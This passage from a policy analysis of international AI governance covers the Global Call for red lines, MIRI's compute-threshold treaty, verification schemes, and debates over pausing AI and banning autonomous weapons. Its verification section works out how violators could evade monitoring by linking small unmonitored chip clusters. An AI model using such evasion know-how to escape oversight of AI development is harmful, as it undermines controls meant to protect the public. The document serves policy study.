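Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that hosts online forums on AI safety, criticised the Call soon after its launch. He thought the organisers had diluted it so much to win broad support that it barely meant anything, and he compared it to an appeal for governments to govern AI well. He believed a red line needs a clear threshold that triggers drastic action, and he could not find one in the website's examples, which included phrases like "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" that arguably described existing models. He invented deliberately bad red lines, including a ban on AI that threatens many people's jobs, and argued that they fitted the organisers' definition just as well. He also expected conflict later, when signatories discovered that they had supported different things.

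Segerie replied that putting a specific line in the text would probably have ended the project. Even the core team disagreed about wording, and he thought some versions would do more harm than good. The organisers had also left out the word "extinction" because it would have put off most of the heads of state and organisations they wanted. He added that a threshold need not mark a natural boundary. Aviation regulators could have chosen a slightly different acceptable probability of a crash, but it matters that they chose one. A technical body could do the same for AI and update the tests as the science changed. Segerie agreed that the next step was to push for concrete lines and said he had just held a workshop on which to prioritise.

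Habryka was right that the signatures do not show support for any particular prohibition. Segerie's defence was reasonable for a first step, but governments have not taken the second step it depended on. The lack of progress since then does not prove a more specific text would have done better, because the US government might have rejected that too.

A month after the Call, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, released a statement that did name a red line. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed, including Bengio and Hinton, who had also signed the Global Call. This shows that a statement can name a red line and still attract many signatories, though this one was aimed more at the public than at diplomats. It also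 gave no test for recognising when a system is close to superintelligence.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, tries to supply that test and the institutions to apply it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress toward ASI, possibly for decades, and try to bring in every other country. The main limits would apply to *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model:

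- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition would prohibit training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval, and the coalition would monitor the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, shows how strict this limit is. Its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. The limit applies to new training, so people could keep using both models, but no company could train another model on that scale.

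MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. One objection is that people have used models above the limit for years without losing control of the world. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 in 2019, and Segerie acknowledges that, in hindsight, banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. The safety of past models does not show that the next one will be safe, but governments may not accept such a low limit without clearer evidence of danger.

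A compute limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 4.4 × 10²³ after two, which is under the limit. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

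MIRI would ban research that advances toward ASI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Its staff concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop better algorithms from undermining the compute limit. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue. But officials would have to decide which ideas about general AI to allow, and some of those they banned would probably have harmless uses.

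Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb facilities used to develop ASI, and other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. This would apply even to states that had left the agreement. MIRI argues that clear threats make cheating less likely. But an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of crisis that analysts who favour starting with nuclear weapons want to prevent. No government could be sure that its target would honour a promise not to retaliate.

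MIRI accepts other drawbacks. People would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. Governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computing, though MIRI thinks ASI itself would be worse in this respect, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology.

MIRI's staff also admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026) collects statements by Chinese officials, including Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 call for a global AI governance framework "as soon as possible". The statements show some interest in international rules, but such a framework might not include a halt, and in September 2026 China's leaders dismissed Amodei's call for a mere slowdown.

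### MIRI's staged path to a ban

Since governments would not accept the full agreement now, MIRI describes in an appendix how they might reach it in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders would renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. MIRI presents this as building on the Biden–Xi statement about nuclear weapons. Both countries would start tracking AI chips and researching verification.
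2. They would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about important AI systems each year, and warn each other before very large training runs.
3. They would negotiate the limits on training and research and test ways to verify how each side used its chips.
4. The coalition would put the full agreement into force.
5. Countries would use the halt to work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
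6. The world would build superintelligence safely.

The first two stages look much like the arms-control analysts' programme, and governments have already done some of this work. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, although the public details do not include advance warning of training runs.

MIRI calls the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, but the main text says that a staged approach better matches the history of arms control and would let governments act before they were ready for a full agreement. MIRI also comes very close to arguing for starting with consensus in a separate list of steps that governments could take immediately. It suggests US–China hotlines and advises governments to identify "current areas of consensus" and build toward stronger measures.

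The staged path therefore removes much of the disagreement about what American and Chinese officials should discuss first. Supporters of the two approaches still disagree about the purpose of the early steps. An analyst who wants to prevent accidental war can count a working hotline as a success even if nothing follows. For MIRI, the main danger would remain if the hotline never led to limits on training, so the early stages also need to produce chip records and tested methods of verification. MIRI gives no dates for the stages and does not explain what would make leaders move from exchanging information to giving up the most advanced AI. The Cold War offers little assurance that they would do so on their own.

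### Campaigning for the ban first

The campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI want the public and lawmakers to hear about the ban from the start. The disagreement over where to start is partly about honesty and persuasion. Diplomats can begin with a hotline while campaigners openly call for the ban.

The London-based group ControlAI argues that politicians cannot act on a danger that nobody has plainly explained to them. Its staff brief lawmakers directly on the risk of extinction and ask them to oppose the development of superintelligence. If campaigners asked only for modest rules, lawmakers might pass them and reasonably believe they had dealt with the problem. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposes preventing superintelligence for at least twenty years. To support that prohibition, the plan would also ban precursors, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems, and require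 licences for powerful models.

ControlAI has also found a broader message useful. By December 2025, more than a hundred British parliamentarians had supported its campaign statement, which warned that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. The statement asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems but did not explicitly demand a ban. Some supporters may want much less than ControlAI does, which is a milder version of the problem Habryka saw in the Global Call.

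PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, calls for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. It argues that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so governments that wait for a dangerous capability to appear may act too late. It wants a treaty because a company or country that stopped alone would fear losing to its rivals. It thinks national rules can help but cannot end that race by themselves.

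Lawmakers who find a halt extreme may stop listening to the people who propose it. But PauseAI has not made support for the ban a condition of working with others. It signed the Global Call alongside Z.ai, which trains the kind of general-purpose models that PauseAI wants to halt.

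## Whether hard limits can be agreed, checked and reached in time

### How long an agreement can wait

If armed forces absorb AI as slowly as Perry World House expects, diplomats have some time to negotiate. But Scher and colleagues at MIRI think delay is dangerous. They warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI chips will spread, more manufacturers will be able to make them, and AI systems will speed up AI research. Any of these would make a limit on training harder to check.

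Both claims can be true, because one is about military adoption and the other is about frontier development. A navy might take ten years to trust an AI model with anything important, while the company that built the model replaces it within months. A nuclear agreement signed in 2028 might therefore still be useful, but by then a limit on training could be much harder to check.

Most of the evidence on frontier development supports MIRI. In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the technology was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. But waiting may make a limit easier for some governments to accept, because they would know what they were giving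 up. Perry World House notes that governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new.

### What inspectors could check

Training a frontier model is difficult to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips, buildings with a very large power supply, and staff who know what they are working on. But a better algorithm can fit on a laptop, and nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at the building that houses it.

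In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would begin with AI chips. Inspectors could count them at declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make them.

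Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to find out. The operator of a data centre would declare all its computing work. Inspectors would repeat samples of that work on machines both governments trusted and compare the results. They would also estimate the site's total computing, using power meters or similar sensors. If the declared work accounted for all of it, no capacity would be left over for a secret training run.

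The system for checking compliance does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent methods: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, power sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but a government with a small and loyal team might defeat them. Cheats could probably evade the hardware methods until researchers solve many engineering problems. Scher and Thiergart also found that most methods needed years of development.

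Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors might have to find quite small violations. The agreement would ban keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so 16 chips would manage about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, MIRI's threshold for requiring approval, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, its threshold for banning training.

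The cap would therefore stop a small group from training a banned model in any reasonable time, although the group could pass the approval threshold in under three weeks without inspectors seeing its machines. A larger organisation could try to link many small clusters:

| Clusters of 16 chips | Cost at 2025 prices | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5 million | 18 days | 5 years |
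| 10 | $5 million | 2 days | 6 months |
| 100 | $50 million | 4 hours | 18 days |

These times assume that the clusters lose no speed by working together. Real connections would slow them down, but Scher and Thiergart list advances in this kind of distributed training among the core difficulties of verification. Better algorithms would also help a cheat. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, after two years a single cluster could take about 200 days to match what a 10²⁴ run achieves today. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips running for months, so even the hundred-cluster violation might be too small to detect.

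Checking what a model can do would be harder still. Two governments could run the model inside protected hardware that allowed only tests they had both approved, but they would also need to know that the developer had supplied the model it used in practice and that the tests measured the danger. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature. A compute limit avoids this problem only by using the size of a training run as a stand-in for risk, and Baker and colleagues accept that governments would need separate evidence that any such rule made people safer.

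### When inspection reveals too much

Better devices may not solve the political problem with inspections. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side in a war. A government will refuse a deal if proving its compliance would expose it in this way. They found this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

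An inspector who can read a frontier AI company's training code could steal its best ideas. Baker and colleagues hope to reduce this risk by having secured machines analyse the data, so that inspectors would learn whether a company had complied without seeing its code. But both governments would have to trust those machines, and each would worry about hidden flaws in chips the other had designed.

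The nuclear pledge has a worse version of the same problem. To confirm that no AI system could order an American launch, a Chinese inspector would need to examine the American command network's software, and would probably learn how to disable the network. Engineers could also change the software the day after the inspection. The two governments could exchange written launch procedures or invite observers to exercises, but neither measure would rule out a hidden automatic mode. The limit that rivals accept most easily is therefore among the hardest to check, while training compute is at least a quantity inspectors can measure.

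A pledge not to let machines launch nuclear missiles may need less checking, though, than a limit on training far more capable AI. Automated launch can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government would gain little by adopting it secretly, but it might gain a great deal by secretly training such an AI.

### What China hawks and accelerationists object to

China hawks think this temptation would break any treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave perhaps the strongest version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that if both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that a lead of a few months could bring lasting military dominance. Each would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would expect the other to do the same. He wanted the United States to keep a large enough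 lead that it could give up some of it to work on safety.

Hawks can also cite the 2015 agreement between Xi and President Barack Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Senator Ted Cruz argued at a 2025 hearing that the United States should beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening its developers with European-style rules. Baker and colleagues describe Chinese officials backing away from strict AI rules amid similar fears of falling behind.

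*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies to the hawks. It argues that leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, themselves included, would have no reason to cheat, and that an alliance of powerful states could deter any leader who did not understand. It concedes that a state might gamble if it believed that AI had a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. This is a serious weakness, because many of the experts whom MIRI cites put the risk of extinction at around 10%, much closer to that gamble than to certain death. A ban could still work if leaders were less alarmed, but it would then depend much more on verification. The 2015 hacking pledge had no inspections, so it shows the danger of relying on promises but is weaker evidence of whether China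 would cheat under close monitoring.

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, would object to a halt even if everyone obeyed it. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Even Amodei, who disagrees with Andreessen about the risks, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

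This argument depends on how much a ban would lower the risk of human extinction, as some rough arithmetic shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a ban delayed it by ten years. The delay would lead to 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or about 0.75% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the ban would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, that threshold would rise to 3.75 points. Andreessen can accept these numbers and still reject the ban because he thinks the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a basic mistake. Someone who thought the risk was 10%, and that a ban would remove most of it, would support the ban even at the higher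 threshold.

Andreessen also fears how regulators and large companies would use the power that strict rules gave them. Baker and colleagues partly agree, warning that verification could centralise power and hold back innovation. They suggest monitoring only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. MIRI's plan would need to go further, because it would also monitor researchers.

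### What company leaders have proposed

Some company leaders now want to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably.

On 30 November, Amodei set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing, and host evaluators with access like that of employees. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, a rule Mowshowitz (2026) calls a "speed limit" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic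 has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

The speed limit is the part of the plan closest to a red line and addresses the same danger as the limit on AI self-improvement that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. But it would delay self-improvement without forbidding it, and only in the United States. Amodei opposes a general pause and would support one only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reported in December in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. Such a freeze is close to what MIRI proposes, although Amodei does not share its view that a halt is the only acceptable option.

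He also agrees with the hawks about keeping a lead. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he argued in January against supplying chips that would boost China's AI industry while it was still years behind in making its own. But the lead may not leave much time to slow down. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Two 90-day waits would use up that time, on the pessimistic assumption that American companies made no other progress during them.

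Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect it from competitors. The suspicion has some basis, since a rich company can cope with resident evaluators more easily than a new one can. Karpf, who favours regulation, is also suspicious of letting the industry police itself, and pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. But the proposed wait would probably hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up. Amodei's motives also matter less if governments rather than Anthropic write the rules and choose the evaluators.

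### Autonomous weapons as a test case

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have already tried to win a prohibition that major military powers oppose. The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants new international law to ensure human control over the use of force. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement made during the November talks in Geneva, it urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control.

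On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN committee to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States and Russia prefer open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

China supports a binding treaty in principle, but only "when conditions are ripe". Its working paper, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2022), proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) explains that a weapon would be banned only if it were lethal, operated with no possibility of human intervention, could not be switched off, had indiscriminate effects, and evolved beyond human control,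 all at the same time. A drone that chose and killed its own targets would escape the ban if its commander could recall it. China's endorsement of human control may therefore amount to support for a much weaker rule than the one campaigners want.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding ban at the November conference, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that on the last night their planned "protocol", which would have been binding, became an "instrument". At about two in the morning, the text still promised to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions".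 Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

On 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. The decision is progress because earlier talks had aimed only to formulate *elements* of a possible instrument, but it came after more than a decade of discussion, and Russia and the United States can still block the result.

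Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. Opponents of landmines did this after the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines in 1996 but did not ban them. Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty without waiting for the rest. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. It came into force in 1999. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions took a similar route in 2008, and that treaty's members met in Laos in 2026 (Fruet 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*).

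The Mine Ban Treaty did a lot of good although the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Its members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and even the United States largely stopped using them for decades. The treaty has held up less well under military pressure. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, the United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukrainian forces in 2024, and by early 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left the treaty.

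A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers would probably achieve less than the landmine treaty did, because those powers were losing interest in antipersonnel mines in the 1990s and are now investing heavily in autonomy. The comparison with landmines is even weaker for superintelligence. A country that gives up landmines makes its own farmers safer even if Russia keeps its mines. If a hundred countries gave up superintelligence while American and Chinese companies kept pursuing it, people in those countries would face almost the same danger as before. Some of those countries have leverage over the companies, since the most advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch firm. But the Netherlands would have to act against the United States, its most powerful military ally, to use that leverage for a ban.
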